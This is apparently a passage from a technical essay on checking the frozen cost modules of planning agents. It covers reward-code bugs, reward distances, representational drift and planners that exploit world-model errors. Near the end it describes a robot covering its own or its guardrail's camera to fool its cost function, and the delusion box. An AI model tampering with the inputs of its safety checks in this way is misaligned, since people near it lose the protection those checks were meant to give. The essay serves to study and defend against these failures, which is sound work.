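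This failure was obvious to anyone who read the output. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a training run, just as a worker in a Toyota factory can pull the Andon cord to stop the production line. They also came to prefer training the rating network on one batch of data and then freezing it while the language model learns, partly because developers can then work on one component at a time. LeCun's frozen cost module has this advantage from the start, since developers can test it before they connect it to anything that learns.

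A less conspicuous case comes from Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, who reports an audit of the code behind an earlier study. The agents in both studies live in MiniGrid, a set of simulated rooms with keys, doors and boxes. In the earlier study, part of their reward came from satisfying three artificial needs, to explore, to grasp and to open. A hand-written detector decided when an event had occurred that satisfied one of them. The arrangement resembles a small intrinsic cost module, with fixed code that turns events in the world into a number. (Metoyer's main experiment, in which agents could reset their own needs, concerns tampering.)

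The audit found that the detector skipped pickups and door events on the final step of an episode. Its record of the doors was empty throughout the first training episode in each parallel copy of the environment. It never detected when a box was opened. It also had no event for dropping an object, though dropping one would not have satisfied any need in the earlier reward.

A missed box is a coding error only if the need to open was meant to cover boxes. Someone has to settle such questions in the specification before tests can show whether the code is correct. Metoyer settled several of them for the new study. Final-step events and box openings count, and a pickup that completes the task earns no pickup reward. The new detector had to pass 53 tests before training began, and it passed them all. Because the definitions changed, Metoyer treats comparisons between the two studies as qualitative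 only. Agents in the earlier study learned from the incomplete detector, so learning is poor evidence that an agent's reward code is complete.

### Testing the code

The simplest check is a unit test, which runs one piece of code on an input whose correct output somebody has worked out by hand. For the delivery robot, a 5% risk and a distance of 40 metres should give 9. But the test also has to run the map software that supplies the distance. If it passes 40 straight to the cost function, the robot whose map software supplies centimetres also returns 9. A test that starts from two points 40 metres apart on the map returns 405 and exposes the error. The misspelt name and the missing last step also lie between the formula and the rest of the program, so a test of the formula alone would miss them too.

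For complicated terms, people may not know the correct output, but they often know how it should change when an input changes. Adding 10 metres to a route should add exactly 1 to the robot's cost. Raising the risk by one percentage point should also add 1, at any level of risk. A risk term capped at 10 fails this check at a risk of 20%, because raising the risk further adds nothing. Moving a pedestrian from the pavement into the robot's path should never lower the plan's cost.

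Mathematics can also supply checks of this kind. Metoyer's reward at each step equals the drop in the agent's total need. Summing these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate values, so the sum can never exceed the starting need, which was about 0.6396 for the reward under test. Only one episode in the trained agents' records exceeded this limit, by about three billionths, which is the size of a rounding error.

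Rounding also complicates tests that require two results to be identical. Metoyer had to give up on resuming a search on a different kind of computer because four numbers differed by the smallest amount the format can represent. A comparison of two cost functions therefore needs a tolerance large enough to allow for rounding but far too small to hide a real fault.

Developers can check how well their tests detect errors by planting some on purpose, a practice called mutation testing. They make many copies of the program, each with one error, such as a minus sign in front of 100h, 10 in place of 100, a deleted term, or a sum that stops one step early. They run the tests on every copy and count how many copies fail. If all the test routes come from the empty hall, the copy without 100h will pass, and the developers learn that they need test routes with people on them. The count covers only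 the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a high score is weak evidence that the programmer and the tester have not misread the specification in the same way.

Once the agent is running, it helps to log each cost term separately, with its unit, its range, how often it was above 0 and how often a cap applied. A total cost of 4 looks normal whether or not the guardrail works, but 100h staying at exactly 0 over ten thousand trips through a city centre looks suspicious. Somebody still has to compare some of the entries with an outside record, such as street camera footage.

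### Asking the code about extreme cases

Two of the eight checks by Knox and colleagues use a cost or reward function to score a few simple trips whose correct ranking is not in dispute. The researchers applied both checks to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars that gave enough detail for the calculation. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

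The other check looks for an indifference point, the level of risk at which the function rates taking a gamble and declining it equally. Let G stand for the total reward of a trip and p for the probability that a drive succeeds. The indifference point is the p that satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

If a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −10 and staying parked earns 0, then p is 0.5, and a car that crashes on just under half its trips still scores better on average than a parked one. To require no more than one crash in 10,000 trips, the designers would have to score a crash at about −100,000. Under even the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score better than a parked one. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues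 don't hold it to the standards of a real road.

The delivery robot also has an indifference point. Under the specification, a 10-metre detour is worth taking if it removes more than one percentage point of risk. Under the centimetre program, the same detour would have to remove 100 percentage points. A single calculation that includes a person reveals this error, which ten thousand trials in the empty hall could not.

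When a check fails, the fault may be in the specification or in the code. To find out which, the developers have to work out the written formula by hand for the same trips and see whether it gives the same absurd answer. This requires a complete written specification, which is rare in the research literature. Of ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, the rule for ending an episode, the length of a time step and the discount factor (which makes later rewards count for less). For the rest, they had to ask the researchers.

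The other six checks depend more on reading the specification and observing the agent. Four of them check for missing outcomes that matter, terms that count the same thing twice, loopholes that the agent has found, and rewards for a style of driving instead of a result. Thirteen of the 19 papers in the full survey rewarded a style, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, although changing lanes is sometimes safest. The last two check whether the designers tuned the reward by trial and error and whether they described the whole problem. These checks help find a badly chosen cost, but a program could pass all six and still compute distances in the wrong unit, such as centimetres.

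### When two different costs are equivalent

A more thorough test compares the program with a reference implementation, ideally one that another programmer has written from the specification without seeing the original code. If both should compute exactly the same formula, developers can run them on the same inputs and look for differences. The comparison is harder when the outputs may legitimately differ. Developers often rescale a cost or add hints to speed up learning, and they then need to check whether the same behaviour still minimises the altered version.

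Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the hints that are always safe. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and write γ for the discount factor. The altered reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that does best under R′ also does best under R, because the potentials cancel in the sum over a whole sequence of steps. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Over an endless future, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The same result holds for costs.

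For the delivery robot, let Φ be 0.1 times the straight-line distance to the door in metres, and take γ as 1, since every trip ends at the door. The potential is 4 at the start and 0 at the end, so the cost of every completed trip falls by 4. The direct route goes from 9 to 5 and the loop from 5 to 1, so the loop is still the better choice. If the programmer instead subtracts 0.5 for every metre of progress and forgets to add it back when the robot moves away, the bonus outweighs the cost of 0.1 per metre driven, and the robot can lower its total cost indefinitely by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues describe agents that circle in this way, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to hints that do not come from a potential.

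Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change is safe in every environment, except multiplying the reward by a positive number. Another change may be harmless in a particular environment, but showing this requires knowing how that environment works.

When an agent plans only n steps ahead, as LeCun's does, the theorem holds only if the critic has also learned the shaped cost. With γ as 1, shaping changes the cost of a plan by Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since sₙ differs from plan to plan, this can change which plan has the lowest cost. A critic that has learned the shaped cost cancels the difference, because the correct estimate for the final state is then V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ) instead of V(sₙ). Developers who add a hint to the cost function but keep the old critic may change the robot's routes even though the two cost functions are equivalent.

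### Measuring the distance between two costs

The theorem separates equivalent rewards from all others, but it gives no measure of how serious a difference is. Gleave and colleagues propose one, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It starts by putting each reward into a standard form that removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

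Here S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E means the average over these draws. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The next step is to sample many transitions, compute both standardised rewards for each one and find their correlation ρ. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the two rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

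The result depends on which transitions the developers sample. The correlation step alone shows this for the robot, if we treat each route as a single choice with no shaping to remove. In the empty hall, the correct cost and the centimetre cost are perfectly correlated, so their distance is 0. If 100h and 0.1d vary independently and by equal amounts in the sample, ρ is about 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If the risk term varies only a tenth as much, as it might in quiet streets, the distance falls to 0.05, even though the program has the same fault.

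Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. The damage here is the regret, the amount of true reward lost by following the policy that is best under the other function. It is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward and D is the EPIC distance. K measures how well the sample covers the places where the agent will go. If the agent makes some transition a thousand times as often as it appears in the sample, K is at least 1,000, and if the sample omits the transition altogether there is no guarantee. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of ‖R‖₂ · D is already 1,600 at K = 1, so the distance has to be very small before the bound is of practical use.

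Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to make their own method fail. In a simulated maze, "Mirage" was identical to the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gave more reward than the goal did. When they sampled transitions from an expert that went straight to the goal, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, about the same as when they compared the true reward with itself. With random movements it was 0.017, smaller than the distance for a learned reward that trained agents almost perfectly. Only a mixture of expert and random movement, which wandered enough to reach the spot, gave a large distance, 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward. They conclude that any black-box test of a reward function is informative only about the transitions it visits.

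EPIC doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to actions. The EPIC paper illustrates this with two rewards on a small grid with a dangerous edge. If every move succeeds, the best path is the same under both rewards, so they would seem equivalent to someone watching the agent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best path under one of them is safer and further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases.

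A disadvantage of ignoring the environment is that EPIC may evaluate rewards on transitions that could never happen. Wulfe and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward can return inaccurate values for such transitions because it wasn't trained on them. This matters a good deal for a frozen network such as Byrnes's Prosociality Score Model, but little for a handwritten formula.

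Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment into account. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that all work in the same way: standardise each reward, divide it by its overall size, and measure how far apart the results are. One way to standardise uses any fixed policy, even one that acts at random. Write V^π(s) for the total reward that this policy can expect from state s. The standard form is then

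c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where E is the average over the states S′ that may follow action a. This removes shaping, and it also removes any difference in how a reward is spread over the possible results of one action, provided the average is the same. For example, one version of the robot's cost might charge 100 when a collision happens, and another might charge 100h beforehand. If h is the true probability of a collision, the two have the same average and STARC gives them a distance of 0. If h is ten times too low, they are different costs, and a developer who uses the robot's own forecasts as the model of the environment will not find out.

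STARC's guarantees are stronger than EPIC's. A STARC distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies, poor ones included, in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret relative to the range of returns available in that environment, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies would produce high regret. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC lacks both regret guarantees. Its bound depends on the size of the reward values, which may be enormous even when the agent's choices hardly affect its total reward. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

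The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and estimates in larger environments can be far off. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one, so the order was right. A team that uses such estimates therefore has to compare its result with the estimate for two versions it knows are equivalent, since even those may not come out near 0.

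Both methods also ignore positive scaling, which is a serious limitation for a module like LeCun's, where the intrinsic cost is only one part of the total. Multiplying the total by a positive constant doesn't change the agent's behavior, but multiplying one part can. Suppose the guardrail code returns h instead of 100h. Its EPIC and STARC distances from the specification are both 0, but it adds 0.05 to the cost of the direct route instead of 5, and the robot drives past the bus stop. Developers who use these distances have to apply them to the total cost or check the size of each term separately.

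## Does the module read the world correctly?

Even if every term of the delivery robot's cost passes these checks and has the right size, the cost function still gets its inputs from perception and the world model, which both learn. It can therefore compute its formula correctly on inputs that no longer describe the street. Training may change what the encoder's outputs represent, or the planner may choose the plans for which the world model's predictions are most wrong.

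### When the axes turn

An encoder might describe each stretch of a route with only two numbers, where x is the risk of hitting someone, in percentage points, and y is the brightness of the light on a scale from 0 to 10. The designers freeze a guardrail term that is a linear readout, meaning it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are 1 for x and 0 for y, so the term returns x whatever the brightness. The bus stop is in bright sun, with x = 5 and y = 8, so the term returns 5. The loop behind the shelter is empty and in deep shade, so x and y are both 0.

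The encoder then keeps learning and ends up with the same information rotated by 30 degrees. Its first number is now x cos 30° − y sin 30°, or about 0.87x − 0.5y. The frozen term still uses the first number, which for the bus stop is now 0.33. With 4 for the distance, the direct route costs 4.33 and the loop costs 5, so the robot drives past the passengers. On a dark day, when y is 0, the term returns 4.33 for the same risk. The direct route then costs 8.33 and the robot still takes the loop, so a week of tests under heavy cloud would not reveal the fault.

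Little else would look wrong, even in the sun. A rotation preserves distances, so a task cost that measures how far the predicted state is from the goal stays the same, provided the same encoder produces both. The robot still finds the door, and a world model that has learned alongside the encoder predicts as well as before. Training may not prevent the rotation either. The bell-shaped distribution that LeWorldModel's training imposes is isotropic, according to LeCun's Brown slides, meaning it has the same spread in every direction. Rotating the distribution leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't determine which direction represents risk.

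Neuroscientists have seen this effect in brains, where the activity behind a familiar skill changes over weeks while the skill stays intact. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance on that task. Such drift could cause a silent failure because task performance would not reveal it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence while replaying stored examples of the old ones. Accuracy on learned tasks stayed at 95% or more at almost every checkpoint. Yet when they gave the network the same trials of an early task at the two most distant checkpoints, the correlation between its two patterns of activity was only 0.59. The network's output layer had compensated by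 learning along with the rest, which a frozen cost module cannot do.

### How much a fixed readout loses

The closest measurements come from classifiers that researchers fitted to one version of a network and then applied, unchanged, to a later version.

The worst case is a new encoder trained from scratch. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a face-recognition system, which compares two photographs by the distance between their representations. With the system set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the old encoder recognised 78% of pairs showing the same person, and a new one, trained on twice as many people, recognised 87%. When the new encoder processed one photograph of each pair and the old encoder processed the other, the system recognised 0%. A frozen module attached to a separately trained encoder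 would in effect receive noise.

Further training of an existing network does much less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the internal activations of four language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He then applied each probe to two models that developers had trained further from the same base. The direction that separates the two kinds of request had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, started near 0.9 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

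After a rotation by an angle θ, a fixed probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, if the classes form equal round clouds and nothing else changes. For the four more heavily retrained models, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. In Tsatsos's data, the size of the angle did not predict the loss. A rotation harms a readout only if it mixes something new into the direction the readout uses. The robot went wrong because brightness affected its risk readout, and a rotation that exchanged colour for texture would not have affected the guardrail.

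AUC depends only on the order of the scores, though, and a cost module also depends on their level. On a second set of prompts, the probes' default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the four heavily retrained models, they flagged 38% to 68%. A guardrail that compares h with a fixed limit could fail in the same way, blocking everything or nothing even though it ranked plans as well as before. In a weighted sum, the danger is a change of scale, as when the code returned h instead of 100h.

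Longer training on a narrow objective can reduce probe accuracy further. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks a probe that recovers a fact stated in the prompt while reinforcement learning trains the model to write code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. The accuracy of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79%, so roughly half of the loss came from the frozen probe being out of date.

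Where developers attach the module also matters. In Si and Qin's image networks, later layers drifted faster than early ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly reports that probes from a base language model transferred well to its retrained version at the text's own positions, but less well at the position where the answer forms. Early layers would therefore give a frozen cost steadier inputs, but they tend to encode edges and textures, and it is hard to detect "joy in nearby humans" from those.

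### Keeping the inputs' meaning fixed

Freezing the encoder removes drift altogether. DINO-WM's world model, for example, learns to predict in the feature space of a frozen vision network. But the robot can then never learn to see anything new, so an encoder that represents a person in a wheelchair as a bench will always do so. Si and Qin tested a milder constraint, penalising movement of an old task's representation during replay. As they raised the penalty, drift shrank and accuracy on the old task held, but accuracy on newly introduced tasks fell. Their results don't rule out a better penalty that would reduce accuracy on new tasks less.

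An agent can also adapt without changing its encoder. *Stuck in Place* (2026) describes a memory that corrects a world model's predictions near transitions the agent has already experienced, while the network's weights stay fixed. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead updates the world model after every action, before the agent plans again. If those updates change the encoder, developers would have to check a new representation after every action.

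A cost module that reads raw sensors doesn't depend on the encoder. A battery gauge measures voltage however the vision network changes, and several of LeCun's terms (force, heat, voltage) can be measured directly like this. But a planner scores future states, which no sensor has measured yet, so the world model has to predict the gauge's reading, and the cost depends on a learned component again. Raw sensors can therefore make the agent's record of what has happened to it reliable, and give developers a dependable number to compare with the forecast, but they can't make the forecast reliable. They also can't measure terms such as praise or joy.

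A third possibility is to let the encoder learn but train it to remain compatible with what came before. The obvious method, a penalty on the distance between the old and new representations of each picture, failed for Shen and colleagues: matches between old and new encoders rose only from 0% to 3%. They had more success with the old classifier. They froze it, fed it the new encoder's output, and added its errors to the new encoder's training loss:

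loss = error of the new classifier + λ · error of the old, frozen classifier

where λ sets the importance of compatibility. Matches between new and old then reached 80%, better than the old encoder by itself. The new encoder on its own scored 85% instead of 87%, a modest price. A cost module could take the place of the old classifier, with developers penalising the encoder whenever the frozen module misjudges a scene that people have labelled. The labels are essential. If developers trained the encoder simply to make the module's output low, it would learn to represent every street as safe. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, prevent this kind of influence in agents whose drives score the world model's internal state, by blocking the drives' training signal before it reaches the world model.

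Compatibility broke down when Shen and colleagues added a layer that forces every output to be non-negative, and matches fell to 35%. If the drift is a pure rotation, a simpler fix is to rotate the representation back. *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer* (2024) builds on this idea with a layer that can rotate or mirror a representation but not stretch it.

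Whichever method developers choose, they can revalidate the module after each update by re-encoding a set of recorded scenes with known costs. They then compare the module's new outputs with the old, checking the level of the costs as well as their order. Tsatsos recommends measuring this directly over inferring anything from the angle of rotation. The check suits a robot whose makers release an update every few months, but it covers only the scenes in the set, so our robot's set would need to include a bus stop in sunshine. If the module fails, somebody has to refit it, and it is then no longer immutable. LeCun's reason for freezing the cost then applies to the refitting procedure, which has to be controlled by people and fixed labels rather than by the agent's success at keeping its cost low.

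### Weights that change with the task

The configurator can undo all of this without altering the function or its inputs. LeCun allows it to modulate the intrinsic cost, so the robot might have an "urgent" mode in which h counts for less. If the weight on h is w instead of 100, the direct route has a cost of 0.05w + 4 and the loop has a cost of 5. The robot therefore avoids the passengers only if w is above 20, and with a weight of 15 it drives past them.

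A fixed minimum for w would not be enough, because raising the other weights has the same effect as lowering w. If the configurator leaves w at 100 but raises the cost of distance from 0.1 to 0.6 per metre, the 10-metre detour adds 6 to the cost and removes only 5. The specification has to limit the ratio between the weights, the code has to enforce that limit, and the log has to record which weights applied to each decision. If the configurator is itself a learned network that reads the latent state, drift can also change which mode it selects.

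### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even with a stable encoder and fixed weights, forecasts contain errors, and a planner tends to choose plans whose costs it underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true cost of 10, and the agent estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be about 6.8, so it underestimates that plan's cost by about 3.2. The gap is about 3.9 with 10,000 plans and about 4.9 with a million, so the underestimate grows as the agent searches more plans.

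Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and managers pick the project with the highest estimate. In their example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, the errors are as above, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

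These numbers assume that the errors are independent and the plans are equally good. An error shared by all the plans would not change their order. If the plans really differ, the agent can choose one because it is better, and the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this conclusion still held. In the example with 1,000 equal plans, the agent is overconfident but loses nothing by its choice, since every other plan would also have cost 10.

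Estimation errors cause harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 900 of the plans are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 100 are strange, with errors of standard deviation 2. The module will underestimate the cost of the best-looking familiar plan by about 1.6 and that of the best-looking strange plan by about 5. The agent will nearly always choose a strange plan, even if all the strange plans are actually somewhat worse.

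Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with prior knowledge of similar options and gives less weight to unreliable estimates. If true costs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a strange plan whose estimated cost is 5 below average should be treated as only 1 below, while a familiar plan estimated at 2 below should be treated as 1.6 below. The familiar plan is then the better choice. The calculation is easy once the reliability of each estimate is known, but a neural network doesn't supply that figure.

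A hard constraint has the same problem. If all of 1,000 candidate plans are dangerous and the world model wrongly classifies one in 500 as safe, about two will satisfy the constraint, and the robot will carry out one of them instead of stopping.

### Planners that find the errors in a world model

The delivery robot's planner compares thousands of slightly different paths. Suppose the world model correctly predicts h = 0.05 for nearly every path past the bus stop, but wrongly predicts 0.005 for one that runs close to the kerb at an odd angle, because no recorded trip looked like it. That path gets a cost of 4.5, below the loop's 5, so the planner chooses it and sends the robot towards the passengers.

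An adversarial example is an input optimised until a network misreads it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) open *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* with a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence, then ask whether planning produces such examples for a world model. They tested released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method, a common planner. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 from around those, and repeats this 30 times. Unusually, they also ran the current plan in the simulator after every round to compare its predicted cost with its real one.

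On Wall, a task in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the predicted cost fell for all 30 rounds of the search, but the real cost fell for 11 rounds and then rose. Success peaked at 56% of the 148 problems, dropped to 39% by round 30, and was 28% when the researchers ran the search for 60 rounds. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, a share that Tian and colleagues call the adversarial rate. Wherever they could compare the two plans directly, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing one.

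They also executed 50 candidate plans from a single round to see how far the predictions could be trusted. At round 10, the real difference in cost between two plans was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20 it was only 44%, so the planner was by then choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

The cause on Wall was a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model had learned both rates, and its planner exploited the discrepancy with actions that were too large. Validation loss, the usual measure of a world model's quality, was normal, so a verifier relying on it would have missed the problem. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and success rose to 82%.

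*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) helps to explain why. It proves that the regret of a plan with T steps, meaning the extra cost compared with the best plan, is at most

2Tc · √(max over a of R(a))

where c is a constant and R(a) is the model's prediction risk for action a. The bound depends on the worst action available to the planner, whereas a validation loss is an average over the actions that somebody happened to record. The proof also assumes that the present state and action fully determine the next state, which does not hold for a street with pedestrians.

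How often planners do this varies widely. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. With DINO-WM on PushT, the block-pushing task, the rate was 0%. That fits Jia and colleagues' finding that most failures there came from the search missing good plans. More search should help that planner and harm the one on Wall, so developers need to measure which case they have. This takes little effort where a simulator exists, and about 50 problems are enough to start.

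Planning on several levels does not avoid this problem. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that in earlier work on a two-level version of LeWorldModel, the planner exploited the upper level's predictor. In LeCun's example of planning a trip to Paris, the upper level chooses the subgoals, so an error there would make a competent lower level pursue the wrong subgoal.

Frequent replanning hides much of this. When the agent could observe and plan a second time, success on Wall rose to 88% with no other remedy, though that procedure also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans went bad. *Stuck in Place* also cites an analysis in which frozen JEPA models ranked actions wrongly and replanning hid the errors. A robot arm that drops a cube can pick it up again, but a guardrail concerns events that replanning cannot undo, so a high success rate over whole episodes is weak evidence that the guardrail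 works.

None of these planners has a guardrail cost, but Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever a planner optimises against a learned reward model, and they cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), where policies over-optimised such a model. The tabby-cat mosaic demonstrates on a small scale what Byrnes feared for his Prosociality Score Model. The classifier was frozen and intact, but optimisation still found an input that it scored absurdly. The mosaic does not show how easily a robot could create such an input by acting in a real room.

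### Making the planner more cautious

The simplest remedy is to forbid actions more extreme than any in the training data. This cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. It had no effect on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Stopping the search early brought success on Wall to 56%.

Tian and colleagues found that detecting bad plans by the novelty of their predicted future hardly works, because the planner has optimised that future to resemble success. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real picture. The best score of this kind separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUC of 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, where 0.5 is chance.

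Ensembles provide the missing estimate of reliability. Developers train several world models and penalize plans on which the models disagree, as they tend to do far from their training data. With five predictors, success on Wall rose from 39% to 61%. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect it. For example, if every recorded street was quiet, all five models may predict that passengers stand still.

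Tian and colleagues' own remedy does better on their tasks. They train a small network to infer the action that led from one predicted state to the next. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the plan is inconsistent with the predicted states, and they add a penalty proportional to the mismatch. This "round-trip check" raised success on Wall to 76% and on Cube from 64% to 79%, and lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 10%. With another planner on a third world model, success rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most about 3% to the planning time.

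For the delivery robot, such a check would catch a forecast in which the wheels roll one metre but the robot moves two. It would miss the forecast in which the passengers stand still, since that forecast is consistent with the robot's own movements. This is a serious gap in a safety check, because h depends mostly on what people do.

Developers can also make the model more accurate in the states the planner reaches. *Stuck in Place* lists several ways to do this, including repeated retraining on data from the current controller and fine-tuning on adversarial trajectories, which Agrawal, LeCun and colleagues have tried. Carrying out adversarial plans to learn their outcomes is acceptable in a simulator, but not in a public place such as a bus stop. If retraining also changes the encoder, it brings back the drift that a frozen cost module cannot tolerate, so developers should retrain only the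 predictor or revalidate afterward.

### What staying near familiar data costs

Other methods keep the search close to the model's training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains a second network to compress short action sequences into codes and expand the codes back into actions. The planner searches over codes, so almost everything it tries resembles movements from that data.

Byrnes objects that an agent kept near familiar data may stop learning or inventing. Keller and colleagues' results are relevant to the concern about learning. They gave agents 24 different intrinsic drives, let them explore without a task, and tested how well the resulting world models supported later tasks. Drives based on curiosity, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or progress in learning, did best overall. An uncertainty penalty penalizes two of those three. LeCun's list of intrinsic costs includes a drive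 towards new situations, so an agent with both that drive and an uncertainty penalty would have conflicting terms in its cost.

Developers can have an agent seek out the unfamiliar at some times and places and avoid it at others. Keller and colleagues' agents use one policy to explore and another to perform tasks. A robot could likewise explore in a simulator or a fenced yard and avoid the unfamiliar around the public. This answers the objection about learning, as long as the places where the robot explores resemble those where it will work.

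New plans are harder to accommodate because nobody has recorded their outcomes, so an ensemble may disagree about a brilliant idea as much as about a disastrous one. A check for contradictions is easier on new plans than a penalty for novelty, since a new plan can be consistent with its own forecast. Still, on the six combinations with few adversarial plans, Tian and colleagues' check brought no significant gain, and in one of them success was 52% with the check and 67% without it. An agent could run a small experiment to get the missing data before committing to a new plan. But the experiment is also an action in an unfamiliar situation, where the agent's own cost estimate is least reliable, so someone else would have to judge whether it is safe to try.

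## Can the agent interfere with what the module reads?

The planners on Wall failed because their world model made wrong forecasts, but a planner can also evade its cost module with a correct forecast. Suppose the delivery robot has an arm for handing over parcels and has learned that a parcel leaning against its camera hides everyone in view. It can then accurately predict that blocking the camera will bring the measured risk at the bus stop down to zero, even though the cost function is unchanged and the passengers are still there. A better world model would have helped on Wall, but here it would only help the robot predict more reliably what its camera will show.

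### The function and its input

LeCun's rule that nothing may alter the intrinsic cost protects the function but not its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback people use to update the program. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. An agent tampers with the input if it leaves the program unchanged but feeds it misleading information. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

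The parcel interferes with a sensor. Byrnes's robot changes the scene in front of a working camera by playing itself films of happy people. If the module also reads a stored number, such as a record of how long the robot has gone without charging, the agent may be able to overwrite it.

Input tampering is hard to define because inputs also change for innocent reasons, as when the robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues define it as pushing the relationship between the input and the task-relevant features of the world outside the range the designers intended. With the parcel in place, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but people in the street no longer appear in the picture. A specification therefore has to state the intended range, for instance that anyone within 20 metres of the robot's path must be visible. Otherwise an inspector cannot tell whether a robot that parks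 behind a van has tampered with its input.

The robot's one reason not to block its camera is that it needs the camera to find its way. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use different sensors. Engineers might want to give the guardrail its own camera to protect it from faults in the navigation system. But the robot could then cover the guardrail's camera and still find its way.

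### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study input tampering by imagining a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

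The reinforcement-learning agent would use the box if it were confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P, because a real box gives the full reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it sooner. This threshold is 67% for an agent that averages 0.5 and 91% for one that averages 0.9.

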